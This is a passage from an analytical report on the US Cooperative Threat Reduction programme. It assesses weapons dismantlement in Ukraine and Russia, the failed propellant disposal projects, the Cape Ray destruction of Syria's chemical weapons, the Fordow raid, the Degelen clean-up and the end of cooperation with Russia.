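| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Declared chemical agent (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 10% |

DTRA's own percentages are higher because it measured progress against its targets for 2018. For chemical agent, it reported 75 percent when CTR had destroyed about a tenth of the declared stock. In a later summary, DTRA puts the total chemical agent destroyed at over 4,700 tons, including agent from Libya and Syria.

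The warhead figure needs the most care. The later summary repeats the figure of 7,616 but says that destroying the missiles deactivated "up to" that many associated warheads. "Deactivated" means that a warhead has lost its missile. Its owner may have dismantled it, stored it or kept it for another missile. The count includes all the warheads in Ukraine, although Russia removed them, many before most of the American equipment arrived.

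It is harder to establish what happened to the nuclear material inside the warheads. Satellites can confirm that a silo is gone, but inspectors need the owner's permission to check what is in a store. CTR spent about $335 million on a secure store at Mayak, in Russia, for material from dismantled weapons, and handed it over in December 2003. Eighteen months later, GAO reported that Russia had still not signed an agreement letting Americans verify what went into it, after more than ten years of talks.

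The scorecard omits nuclear artillery shells and mines, the weapons that worried Lugar most in 1991, and the new weapons that Russia built in the meantime. It also cannot show how many thefts or sales the programme prevented, although preventing them was its purpose. Nunn and Lugar concede in their foreword to Harahan's history that this number is impossible to know.

### Two failures in Russia

Between 1993 and 2003 the Defense Department spent nearly $200 million on two disposal projects in Russia that never disposed of anything.

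The first was for liquid rocket fuel. Russia had to drain its older missiles before it could scrap them, and it asked for help with 30,000 tonnes of a toxic fuel called heptyl and a larger quantity of oxidiser. The Americans paid for a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to turn the heptyl into commercial chemicals, and started designing another for the oxidiser. In February 2002, when the heptyl plant was nearly ready, a Russian space official confirmed that the fuel tanks were almost empty. Russia had been using the fuel for space launches. By that July the two plants had cost $95.5 million, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002). Looking after the idle heptyl plant cost another $197,000 a month.

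Russian officials explained that by the mid-1990s their storage tanks were full and they had stopped making new heptyl. The American plant, due to start by the end of 1997, was late, and the launch business was growing. The United States had helped that business by signing a 1993 agreement that allowed Russia to sell commercial launches. Russian officials had also told the Pentagon in December 1992 that they would use some of the missile fuel for launches, but only 3,000 tonnes. Launches between 1995 and mid-2002 used about 12,500 tonnes, and engine tests used additional fuel.

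No agreement obliged Russia to deliver any fuel to the plant. The Americans were dealing with Russia's space agency, but the fuel belonged to the Ministry of Defence, and they never sought the right to measure what was in the ministry's tanks. They could audit the containers they had supplied for moving the fuel, but the auditors had neither the equipment nor the training to open them safely. Instead, they checked serial numbers and relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside. Even these audits stopped after June 1999, because the two governments had not agreed on new procedures for them. Russia got rid of much of the fuel, so the failure mainly wasted money that CTR could have spent on eliminating other weapons.

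The other project was a plant to burn the propellant from 916 solid-fuel rocket motors in a closed system. Lockheed Martin won the contract in April 1997, for a site at Perm. Residents voted against the plant that December, and the Russian government moved it to Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, where people also protested. In January 2003 Russian officials told the Pentagon that they could not provide the land, and the plant was never built. The United States had already spent $99.7 million on the project, including roads, utilities and a design, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003).

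The Pentagon had plenty of warning. In January 1997 its technical reviewers called the environmental permit a political problem that might be extremely difficult to overcome. In April a senior Russian defence ministry official wrote that local opinion would decide the plant's fate and that Moscow probably could not change it. Yet the contract covered both design and construction and never required managers to stop and check that they had a site. Lockheed Martin and its successor received $17.5 million before a feasibility study was completed in May 1999, and another $55 million over the next two years while Russian officials were still evaluating the study. Project plans did not list the land as a risk until April 2002.

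At both Votkinsk and Krasnoyarsk, the Americans had consent from a government body that could not deliver what the project needed. The national government had agreed to the Votkinsk plant, but under Russian rules it could not allocate the land without the local government's agreement. At Krasnoyarsk, the agency that agreed to the project did not control the fuel.

### What changed afterwards

Part of the trouble was that the Pentagon office that was supposed to oversee the cost and progress of CTR projects had several key posts vacant until July 2003. Policy staff filled in, but their director told GAO that they lacked the technical expertise and did not know the department's acquisition rules.

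The department filled the posts and began setting out each side's duties in a Joint Requirements and Implementation Plan. If one side fails to do its part, the other can stop work. In 2004, for example, American officials halted new construction at a chemical weapons destruction plant in Russia for about three months, until the Russians dropped their demand for changes to a boiler house. The two governments also began reviewing the projects together twice a year.

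DTRA now divides each project into three phases, and a senior official must approve each move to the next phase. This allowed the department to abandon a missile project in Ukraine in 2003, while the project was still in development, because the department considered Ukraine's preferred destruction method too risky. For the solid rocket motors, DTRA agreed to reimburse Russia only after Russia had burned the propellant, so that Russia would bear the cost of any further delay.

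Of the 30 officials GAO interviewed, 24 said the new system had improved the work, though these officials also ran it. GAO found that the department still had no procedure for reviewing finished projects and learning from them. The inspector general had also wanted agreements with Russia to specify remedies if Russia failed to deliver, but the Pentagon's policy chief doubted that this would be good policy. The new safeguards reduce US losses when a host country changes its mind, but they cannot make it go through with the work.

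### Would Russia have done it anyway?

One objection to CTR is that the Soviet successor states would have dismantled most of these weapons without American money. START already required many of the eliminations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* describes the aid as helping those states eliminate delivery systems under the treaty. Some of the missiles were also wearing out. In June 1993, before any agreement on equipment, Mikhtyuk ordered two SS-19 regiments out of service because their parts were obsolete or broken.

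The objection is fairly strong for the removal of the missiles, since Ukraine's rocket army had emptied 80 of the 130 silos by the end of 1995, mostly with its own equipment. It is much weaker for the silos, because Ukraine's ministries had little or no money and large-scale demolition began only once the American contract was in place. The promise of aid probably also made disarmament easier for Ukrainians to accept. Ukraine's defence minister later recalled that not everyone had welcomed giving up the weapons. By January 1996 the programme had paid for 203 houses and 135 flats for officers of the rocket army, which the present law would rule out.

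The evidence from Russia is more mixed. Russia found its own use for the heptyl, and after the Votkinsk plant fell through it proposed burning the motors at existing open-air stands. But its requests for help increased after the rouble collapsed in 1998, which suggests that a shortage of money was holding the work back. The objection is also weaker for the security work. CTR improved protection at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of warheads, mostly to safer storage or to dismantlement. These measures dealt directly with the risk of theft, which was not the subject of START.

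A related complaint is that Russia spent the savings on new weapons, but American help saved Russia money only on work it would otherwise have paid for itself. If Russia would have left a submarine to rust at the dockside, American money to scrap it freed nothing for the arms budget. Both objections are therefore strongest for projects that Russia had the means and a reason to carry out alone.

Equipment and services are also harder to divert than cash, but Russia's defence ministry still sold the heptyl for space launches after the United States had spent at least $41.7 million on transporting and storing missile fuel and oxidiser. The Department of Defense Inspector General recommended asking Russia to put the proceeds into CTR work, and the Pentagon agreed that someone should monitor them. Paying Russia for each motor it burned avoided another unused plant but made diversion easier.

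On balance, CTR made its clearest difference in Ukraine and in the protection of Russian warheads. For the Russian missiles and submarines that START already covered, it probably sped up dismantlement more than it changed the outcome.

### What the programme does now

Dismantling weapons had become a small part of CTR by the mid-2010s. For fiscal 2016, DTRA requested $1.3 million to eliminate missiles, submarines and similar systems, and $265 million, almost three-quarters of the CTR budget, for work on dangerous diseases. The programme still takes on one-off elimination projects, such as the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons, but most of its work is now helping other countries to guard, detect and intercept dangerous materials.

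The table gives partner numbers and examples for its five lines of effort, from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's account of fiscal 2025.

| Line of effort | Partner countries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threat reduction | 25 | Renovating a high-containment animal disease laboratory in Thailand |
| Proliferation prevention | 16 | Training 32 Moldovan border police to use radiation detectors |
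| Global nuclear security | 6 | Testing South Korean teams on identifying nuclear material in wartime |
| Chemical security and elimination | 9 | Training 20 Moroccan forensic staff to deal with biological toxins |
| Delivery systems threat reduction | Not given | Disposing of one million pounds of a seized missile-fuel ingredient |

Success is harder to prove in this kind of work than it was with silos. DTRA can count the border police it has trained, but that number is weak evidence that they would catch a smuggler.

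The seized ingredient was sodium perchlorate, which manufacturers can convert into the oxidiser for solid rocket motors. A partner government had intercepted about 450 tonnes of it, and DTRA finished disposing of it in fiscal 2025. DTRA says the disposal prevented several ballistic missiles from being built, but names neither the partner nor the country that wanted the chemical. The partner used its own compulsory powers to seize the shipment, and CTR then disposed of the material with the partner's consent.

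In May 2026 DTRA helped the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, to remove a radioactive source from Guatemala. The source was cobalt-60 inside a disused American cancer-treatment machine. A thief could have used it in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. According to NNSA (2026), a team from its Los Alamos laboratory packed the source and DTRA transported it to the United States for secure storage. Guatemala's energy ministry and its national centre for radioactive waste helped with transport, logistics and security.

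## When has DTRA's research changed what happened in the field?

Little of the dismantlement in Ukraine needed new science. The crews used cranes, cutting tools and explosives, and the hard parts were taxes, permits and contracts. If all of CTR's work were like that, the programme would gain almost nothing from sharing an agency with a research directorate.

The best evidence that joining research with field operations can help comes from Syria in 2013 and 2014. Three other cases help explain why: a bombing raid in Iran, a sealed test site in Kazakhstan and a network of monitoring stations. In each case it matters who saw the need, who paid, who built the tool, how long it took and whether separate agencies could have done the same.

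### Syria: a machine built before the deal

In 2012 Syria was in the middle of a civil war, with about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients in store. American officials feared that the government would use them, or would lose them to groups such as Islamic State. Mauroni (2017), in *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons*, traces the need for new equipment to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In 2012 it formally stated that it needed a way to destroy chemical weapons near where they were stored. In August a senior Pentagon official told DTRA to prepare options using CTR. (Mauroni directed an Air Force research centre and had earlier managed some of DTRA's chemical and biological science.)

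The technical work began on 27 December 2012. A Pentagon advisory committee asked the Army's Edgewood Chemical Biological Center in Maryland what equipment could destroy large quantities of liquid agent at a remote and possibly dangerous site, and be available within a year. Edgewood's field team had decades of experience in destroying old chemical munitions. DTRA's deputy director and a colleague visited Edgewood at about that time and suggested an incinerator. Feeney (2024) recounts in *Army Marks 10-Year Anniversary of Syrian Chemical Agent Destruction* that Timothy Blades, who led the field team, immediately rejected the idea because an incinerator would take too long to build and would need too many operators and supplies. He proposed hydrolysis instead.

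Hydrolysis uses water to break a chemical apart. Operators pump the agent into a closed reactor and mix it with hot water, a caustic solution or both. The reaction turns the agent into compounds that nobody can use as a weapon. The operators test the product to confirm that the agent is gone, make it less acidic and pump it into a storage tank. The product is still corrosive, but a commercial hazardous-waste plant can burn it.

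The process creates about ten times as much waste as there was agent, and engineers have to adjust it for each chemical, whereas an incinerator will burn almost anything. Adjustment was less of a problem in Syria because American intelligence on the stockpile was so good that Edgewood could design for a known set of chemicals. Andrew Weber, the assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, told reporters afterwards that most of the stockpile was liquid in one- and two-ton containers, because the Syrians filled their munitions only just before use (Pellerin, 2014, *Pentagon Official Reviews Success in Counter-WMD Program*).

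An Army plant at Aberdeen, next to Edgewood, had already used this chemistry to destroy 1,621 tons of American mustard agent between 2003 and 2005. The new task was to fit such a plant into shipping containers. According to Blades's *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System Design and Deployment*, the system had to destroy 99.9 percent of the agent, process at least three tonnes a day, run around the clock and be ready within ten days of reaching a site. His team took two surplus reactor vessels from the Aberdeen plant, fitted duplicate pumps and valves, and colour-coded the parts so that a crew could assemble them quickly. They chose analogue gauges because they were tougher and easier to repair than digital ones.

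DTRA supplied the $10 million to build and test the first Field Deployable Hydrolysis System through the chemical and biological research it manages for the whole military. Kenneth Myers, then DTRA's director, called this "seed money" in testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2015* (2014). The money arrived on 4 February 2013, and Edgewood demonstrated a working system on 27 June, about 20 weeks later. That day, responsibility for the system passed to the office that buys chemical and biological defence equipment for the forces. The Army later spent $25 million on six more.

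Eight weeks later, on 21 August, Syrian forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to more than 1,400. President Obama threatened air strikes. In September the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile by 30 June 2014. In return, the United States would not attack. Syria therefore consented under threat of force, unlike most countries CTR has worked with.

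The machine's existence seems to have affected the negotiations. According to Feeney, the Russian delegation at first dismissed portable hydrolysis as "totally impossible". An American engineer then took them through a diagram, and a Russian specialist in chemical destruction said it would work. Weber thought the ability to move and destroy the chemicals was critical in persuading other governments that removing them from Syria was an option. Both accounts come from the department that built the system, but the dates support them, since the Americans had a tested prototype 11 weeks before the Geneva agreement.

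### Aboard the Cape Ray

The system was not designed for use on a ship. *Defense Threat Reduction Agency Historic and Unique Chemical Weapons Elimination Mission* (Chaney, 2021) reports that the first plan was to put it on the Syrian side of the border with Jordan, but officials found that politically unacceptable. The second plan was to use another country's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to each other, so the UN Security Council had to approve an exception. American diplomats then approached Italy, Jordan, France, Belgium, Norway, Russia and Germany, but none would take the work. Albania considered it and refused in November 2013 after public concern about health and the environment.

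DTRA and Edgewood staff now returned to the idea of using a ship, which they had raised earlier and some senior officials had dismissed as unrealistic. The government owned a 647-foot cargo ship, the Cape Ray, which it kept in reserve for moving military vehicles. Engineers started installing two hydrolysis systems on 2 December. They sealed the deck around them, filtered the air through carbon and braced the equipment against the roll of the sea. The ship left Virginia on 27 January 2014.

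The Cape Ray then waited in Spain for more than four months, because Syria was late in delivering the chemicals to the port of Latakia. The last shipment left Syria on 23 June, and crews moved the most dangerous chemicals from a Danish ship to the Cape Ray at an Italian port in early July. Destruction began on 7 July and ended on 17 August. In those 42 days, the ship's two systems destroyed about 580 tonnes of DF, the main ingredient of sarin, and 20 tonnes of mustard agent. That averages about 14 tonnes a day, far below the 50 tonnes the systems could process in ideal conditions, but the work still finished well within the roughly 90 days planners had allowed. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, monitored the work throughout, according to the OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the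 Cape Ray* (2014).

Edgewood's team had to solve two serious problems at sea. When they made the waste less acidic, salts settled in the mixing tanks as a clay-like sludge that they could not flush out. They bypassed the tanks, ran hoses directly to the storage containers on deck and stirred the liquid there with compressed air. The ship was also becoming top-heavy as it burned the fuel low in its hull and the crew pumped waste to the upper deck. The engineers calculated that they had 39 days of operations, plus a few days to reach port, before the ship risked capsizing. Afterwards they found errors in their figures and realised that the ship had been at risk for the final week. The team could probably change the process mid-mission because the people who designed the equipment were aboard to operate it.

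Feeney's article credits the Cape Ray with destroying all 1,300 tonnes of Syria's chemicals, but the ship handled less than half. According to Mauroni's figures, commercial plants in Finland, Britain and the United States disposed of about 570 tonnes of other chemicals, and Syria promised to destroy 130 tonnes of alcohol itself. German and Finnish plants burned the 6,000 tonnes of waste from the Cape Ray, and by June 2015 inspectors had verified that all of it was destroyed.

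The full cost of the mission is uncertain. Mauroni identifies $35 million for the seven hydrolysis systems, about $60 million from the Army's chemical destruction programme and $150 million from CTR, which also bought equipment for inspectors and for border forces in Jordan and Turkey. The OPCW paid commercial plants about $50 million more. By one estimate the total may have reached $400 million to $500 million, which would make DTRA's $10 million for the prototype about 2 percent of it.

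The operation removed the stockpile that Syria had declared, but Syria may not have declared everything. In May 2015 inspectors found traces of nerve agent ingredients at an undeclared military site, and some analysts suspect that Syria held back 10 to 15 percent of its stockpile. An apparent nerve agent attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. Syrian forces also continued to drop chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the mission was not meant to remove.

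### Did the work need a joint agency?

Separate agencies carried out most of the Syrian mission. Sixty-four staff from Edgewood, which belongs to the Army, volunteered to run the chemical operations. A contractor sailed the ship, the Transportation Department owned it, and the Navy had overall command. DTRA supplied planning, money and a support contractor, Parsons. DTRA's own project officer, Scott Crow, told Chaney that the agency "got a lot of credit" but that the people aboard deserved it.

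The Pentagon also had a standing command for this kind of task, activated in February 2012 to eliminate other countries' WMD and based in the same building as DTRA. It had too few dedicated staff, and its plans depended on civilian agencies that had never agreed to their roles or practised them. Mauroni concludes that the command was not central to the mission. Instead, a group of senior officials coordinated the work. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, had set up the group in January 2013, and it brought together DTRA, the Army and the buyers of equipment every two weeks. Myers told the Senate that Kendall, his superior, had been critical in getting the different offices to agree.

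DTRA's advantage was that it could pay for a prototype before there was a mission and, through CTR, pay for the mission once there was one. The money came from separate accounts, but one director knew about both. Two agencies could have done the same if each had been willing to pay for its part. But the first would have had to spend $10 million on equipment that only the second might use, when no one knew whether Syria would ever let the second agency in.

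In hindsight, Edgewood could have started later and still been ready in time, because Syria delivered its chemicals late. If Edgewood had received its first request when the Geneva talks ended in September 2013 and had worked at the same speed, the prototype would have been ready in March 2014 and the ship in May, before the chemicals arrived in July. But nobody in Geneva could count on Syria's delays, and the original schedule required Syria to remove all its chemicals by early February. Without the early work, negotiators would also have had to propose removal before they had a working machine.

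Preparing early also meant paying for equipment that the mission did not use. The Army first planned to deploy six hydrolysis systems at two or three sites in Syria. It ended up with seven, and the Cape Ray carried two. The extra cost was still modest compared with that of the whole mission. Kendall described the alternative to reporters before the ship sailed, as quoted in the Defense Media Network's *The M/V Cape Ray Readies to Destroy Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2014): "We could have waited to see what happened and then reacted".

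Libya may be a second example. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Fiscal Year 2015 Budget Request for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (2014), Myers said that DTRA had known about Libya's chemical weapons for years. Its research arm had already worked out a technical solution with Edgewood's experts, so the agency could move quickly once the Libyan government was willing to cooperate. By early 2014 the work had destroyed 517 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, eight large bombs and 45 tubes. The pattern matches Syria's, but Myers gave no dates or costs for the research, so it is hard to tell how much time it saved.

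### Fordow: research joined to force

On 22 June 2025 American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant built inside a mountain. Four days later General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that preparation for the attack had begun in 2009, when officials showed a DTRA officer secret intelligence about a construction project in Iran. In the briefing, which DTRA has published, he called the agency "the world's leading expert on deeply buried underground targets".

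A colleague soon joined the officer, and the two studied Fordow for more than 15 years. They examined its geology, the building materials and the rock the Iranians dug out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dan Caine praises officers who started Fordow operation planning 15 years ago*. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could adequately strike the site, Deseret News (2025) reported. DTRA then helped develop the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes. It helped test the bomb before passing it to the Air Force, according to Vergun (2025), in *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success*. Its engineers also updated the software that planners use to match weapons to targets. Seven bombers carried 14 of these bombs on the raid.

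In this case the researchers themselves saw the need. They had years to study one place, and their agency also tested weapons against buried structures. This is a good argument for keeping analysts and engineers together. It is a better argument than Syria, because most of the engineering for Syria happened outside DTRA. The Air Force still flew the mission, so DTRA needed to hand its work over well more than it needed to command the operation. The accounts don't include the cost of DTRA's part.

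One weakness in this evidence is that Caine praised DTRA while the administration was defending the raid against reports that it had achieved little. Officials said that the strikes had significantly damaged all three sites. A leaked preliminary intelligence assessment, made with low confidence, suggested minimal damage, but American and Israeli officials rejected it, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Either way, the attackers had to judge the result from outside, whereas inspectors on the Cape Ray watched the destruction and could certify how much the crew had destroyed.

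Fordow therefore shows that DTRA's research can change what happens in the field, though in this case it did so through force. The engineers needed no permission from Iran, but they had to estimate what lay under the rock because they could not go in and look.

### Degelen: what the owners knew

The Soviet Union carried out more than 200 nuclear tests in tunnels under Degelen Mountain, in what is now Kazakhstan. Some of them left behind recoverable plutonium, enough for a dozen or more bombs. Harrell and Hoffman describe the clean-up in *Plutonium Mountain* (2013).

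In the late 1990s CTR paid to close the tunnels so that no one could use them for tests again. The seals were not designed to keep out thieves, and people looking for copper cable and steel rails dug back in. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw signs of the digging on a visit in 1998. He took the problem to Russian weapons scientists he had known since the early 1990s. Their help was essential because Russia had the records of what each test had left behind and treated them as secret.

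The three countries then worked through the site in stages, as the Russians disclosed more. Crews pumped special concrete into tunnels and containers to make the plutonium very hard to extract. They finished in October 2012, after the United States had spent about $150 million.

Hecker, a visiting scientist, recognised the danger, CTR paid, and Kazakh crews did most of the physical work using information from the Russians. DTRA's specialists contributed, but the work did not depend on a laboratory breakthrough. The slowest part was getting the Russians to say where the plutonium was, and better instruments could not have replaced that information. Hecker's contacts came from an Energy Department laboratory, so the trust needed to get it had developed outside DTRA. Involving researchers still helped, because the Russian scientists were willing to discuss matters with fellow weapons designers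 that they might not have discussed with contract managers.

### Monitoring stations: research as a permanent service

DTRA installs, runs and maintains 32 nuclear-test monitoring stations, which detect tremors, sound or airborne radioactive material. They make up most of the American part of the worldwide network.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency measures the performance of its seismic, sound and radioactivity stations by data availability, the share of time a station provides usable data. In fiscal 2025 the seismic and sound stations achieved 99 percent, against a target of 98, and the radioactivity stations achieved 98 percent, against a target of 95. The agency also runs a laboratory that analyses radioactive samples and must pass a proficiency test every year.

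These figures show that the stations are reliable, but they don't show whether the stations would catch a small or well-hidden test. Reliability is still an achievement, and many research programmes never attempt it. A monitoring station has to work every day for decades, not just on the day of a demonstration as a prototype does, so it needs someone to replace its parts and a budget to pay for them. DTRA covers the cost from its operations account, so the stations don't have to compete with new research for funding each year.

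Another agency could run the stations equally well. The need for them came from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the technical standards come from the international organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. DTRA provides a permanent owner for the equipment and shares improvements in how to run it with the rest of the network.

### How typical are these successes?

Most of CTR's dismantlement used commercial methods, as in Ukraine. CTR attempted more ambitious plants in Russia, but the one at Krasnoyarsk failed for lack of fuel and the one at Votkinsk for lack of land, and better science would not have saved either.

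DTRA's research also serves mostly military customers. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) describes the agency's research portfolio as "specifically oriented toward China's WMD development". DTRA's *Research & Development (RD) Directorate* (2025) lists 11 achievements between 2015 and 2025, including a protective suit, sensors for an armoured vehicle, software for estimating how military units would fare after a nuclear explosion, and the weapons used in Yemen and Iran. The only one that closely resembles CTR's work is a set of computer models intended to remove the need for stocks of live rinderpest, a cattle virus, in 20 African countries.

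The same document counts 165 technologies the directorate has passed to customers since fiscal 2022, but does not give the number that went to CTR. A few well-known missions are not enough to show how often the research helps, particularly when most of the accounts come from officials who took part. Finding that out would require a list of every tool DTRA developed with CTR in mind, including those nobody used.

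### Which arrangement made the difference?

The table compares four possible explanations for the successes.

| Case | Early preparation | Shared budget | Standing specialists | Single chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | Prototype ready 11 weeks before the deal | Separate accounts under one director | Edgewood's field team | No: Army, Navy, DTRA and others |
| Fordow | More than 15 years of study | Unclear | Two officers on one target | No: the Air Force flew the raid |
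| Degelen | Little | CTR paid | Scientists with long-standing Russian contacts | No: three governments |
| Monitoring stations | Not relevant | Operations money pays for running them | Permanent operators | Largely: DTRA installs and runs them |

The evidence is strongest that DTRA's research changes what happens in the field when preparation starts early. Early preparation mattered at Fordow and in Syria, and probably in Libya, although these missions had little else in common. It also cost little in Syria. Weber told the House hearing that the lessons were flexible funding, close work with the intelligence agencies and portable equipment. All three help an agency prepare for a particular hazard before it has access to the site.

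Having specialists already on staff matters almost as much as early preparation, which depends on them. Edgewood's staff could design a system in weeks and fix the process at sea because they had already destroyed mustard agent on an industrial scale. Since they did not work for DTRA, employing all such specialists seems less important for an agency than having quick access to them and an established way to pay them.

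The case for a shared budget is weaker. A shared budget made the Syrian prototype easier to fund, because the agency taking the risk could also expect to use the result. But a senior official with influence over two agencies could have achieved much the same, and Kendall's group did much of that work anyway.

The evidence is weakest for a single chain of command. It suits a permanent service such as the monitoring stations, where the task hardly changes. The larger missions all involved more than one organisation, and the one headquarters the Pentagon created to lead the elimination of WMD played little part in Syria.

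Mauroni doubts that the Syrian success could be repeated. The Americans had time to design a solution for a known stockpile before Syria agreed to disarm, and Syria then largely cooperated. He argues that every such mission will be improvised to some extent, so a general-purpose elimination force would be hard to design and expensive to keep. He would rather build on CTR, which already has money and experience, and on the Army's existing specialists. Rebecca Hersman, then the Pentagon official responsible for policy on countering WMD, was more hopeful, telling the Senate that this kind of collaboration "can't be the exception; it must be the rule".

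Mauroni makes the stronger case about permanent forces, given how little the standing headquarters contributed. His point about luck is weaker. The Pentagon had identified Syria's stockpile as a danger, learned what was in it and paid for a machine to destroy it while Syria still looked unlikely to agree to disarm. It could do the same for other known stockpiles if it accepted that some of the machines would stay in storage.

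## What happens when a host country refuses, or Washington loses interest?

The United States could build a machine to destroy Syria's chemicals before Syria agreed to give them up, but it could not use the machine until Syria agreed. A project that has already started also depends on the host's agreement, which the host can withdraw. Russia, where CTR did most of its dismantling, withdrew its agreement in 2012.

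### How the work in Russia ended

The 1992 umbrella agreement with Russia, extended in 1999 and 2006, was due to expire in June 2013. In 2012 Washington offered a new draft that Lugar described as virtually identical to the existing text. Collina reports in *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* that on 10 October Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, ruled out another extension. The Foreign Ministry said the same day that any further cooperation needed "a more modern legal framework".

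Moscow had several complaints. American officials said their Russian counterparts had told them that Russia no longer needed the money and wanted to guard its state secrets, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement* (2012). Digges (2013) reported that the Foreign Ministry was also tired of seeing Russia treated as a charity case. Under the old agreement Russia bore almost all the liability for accidents, even those caused by American contractors, and a dispute over this had nearly ended the programme in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* adds the complaint that Americans visited Russian weapons sites but Russians had no matching right under CTR to visit American ones. Russians lacked that right because Russia was not paying for any work at the American sites.

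Russia's decision to take back the most sensitive work probably had more to do with a combination of money and secrecy than with liability. The replacement agreement of 14 June 2013 largely met Russia's complaint about liability by letting it go to court if the two sides could not settle a claim within 90 days. Even so, according to Horner and Collina, in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, Russia undertook to finish destroying its missiles and chemical weapons at its own expense, and its defence ministry had no part in the new agreement. In the 1990s Russia needed the money enough to put up with foreigners at its bases, but by 2012 it no longer did.

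The White House (2013) presented the new agreement as a framework for continued joint work on nuclear security. Thomas Moore, a former aide to Lugar, thought the joint effort had ended. He was nearly right about DTRA's role, since the Energy Department was expected to lead most of the remaining work.

That work shrank too after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. At a meeting in a Moscow hotel that December, Russian officials said that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, would accept no more American security help at a number of sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it was "no longer politically sustainable" in Russia to admit to needing such help. Rosatom told TASS that cooperation would continue, but blamed Washington for any interruption because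 the United States had cut off nuclear energy and science cooperation as part of its sanctions over Ukraine. In *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*, Bunn's Belfer Center interpreted the statement as an attempt to avoid responsibility. Still, the American cut-off was real, and it gave Russia one less reason to continue working with the United States on security.

### What Washington could no longer see

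The table draws on Horner and Collina and on Bunn's list in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

| Joint work | After June 2013 | By January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying Russian missiles and chemical weapons | Russia alone | Russia alone |
| Security at defence ministry warhead sites | Ended | Ended |
| Security at nuclear weapons plants and large fuel-processing plants | Continued | Ended |
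| Converting Russian reactors to fuel unsuitable for bombs | Continued | Stopped |
| Returning Russian-supplied bomb-grade uranium from other countries | Continued | Continued |
| Security at a few sites outside Rosatom and the defence ministry | Continued | Continued |

CTR had finished most of its improvements at the warhead sites before the 2013 deadline, but the training, testing and maintenance that should have followed never took place. Alarms break and guards grow careless over time, and American visits had been one way to catch these problems. Bunn judged in 2015 that Russian nuclear security was dramatically better than in the 1990s but still had weaknesses that thieves could exploit. With no projects at most of the important sites, American specialists had little chance to learn whether security was getting better or worse.

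Both countries lost when cooperation ended. In the 1990s, Russian specialists had found a bug in American-supplied accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records.

Russia kept destroying its declared chemical weapons after CTR ended, and international inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that it had finished. A treaty required Russia to destroy them, and the inspectors' right to watch did not depend on American money. No comparable inspectorate monitored security at Russian warhead stores, so the end of CTR did more harm there. The chemical inspectors could confirm the destruction only of weapons Russia had declared. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type Russia had never declared, in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain held Russia responsible.

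Treaties can also lapse. Inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. DTRA still carries out inspections under the narrower agreement on shut-down plutonium reactors, which has outlasted both CTR in Russia and New START.

### The dispute over the biological laboratories

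CTR's biological programme has suffered more from accusations than from refusals. It helps other countries diagnose dangerous diseases, report outbreaks and secure the samples. It built the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, which opened in 2011 and is run by Georgia's public health agency. It has worked in Ukraine since 2005 under an agreement with the health ministry. The Pentagon said in June 2022 that the United States had spent about $200 million there on 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites for human and animal disease. Such laboratories keep live germs because staff need reference samples to identify an outbreak.

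Russia had long alleged that the Tbilisi laboratory was a weapons facility. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it made similar charges about the Ukrainian laboratories and took them to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the four points on which Russia relied at a special meeting in Geneva that September:

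- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare;
- germ collections in Ukraine that, it said, had little to do with the country's common diseases;
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- DTRA's funding of the laboratories through CTR.

None of these is evidence that anyone made a weapon. A patent or a drone shows at most what somebody could do. A laboratory set up to detect rare and dangerous diseases will hold germs that are uncommon locally. The funding was not secret, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) itself cites the 2005 agreement as the legal basis for the work.

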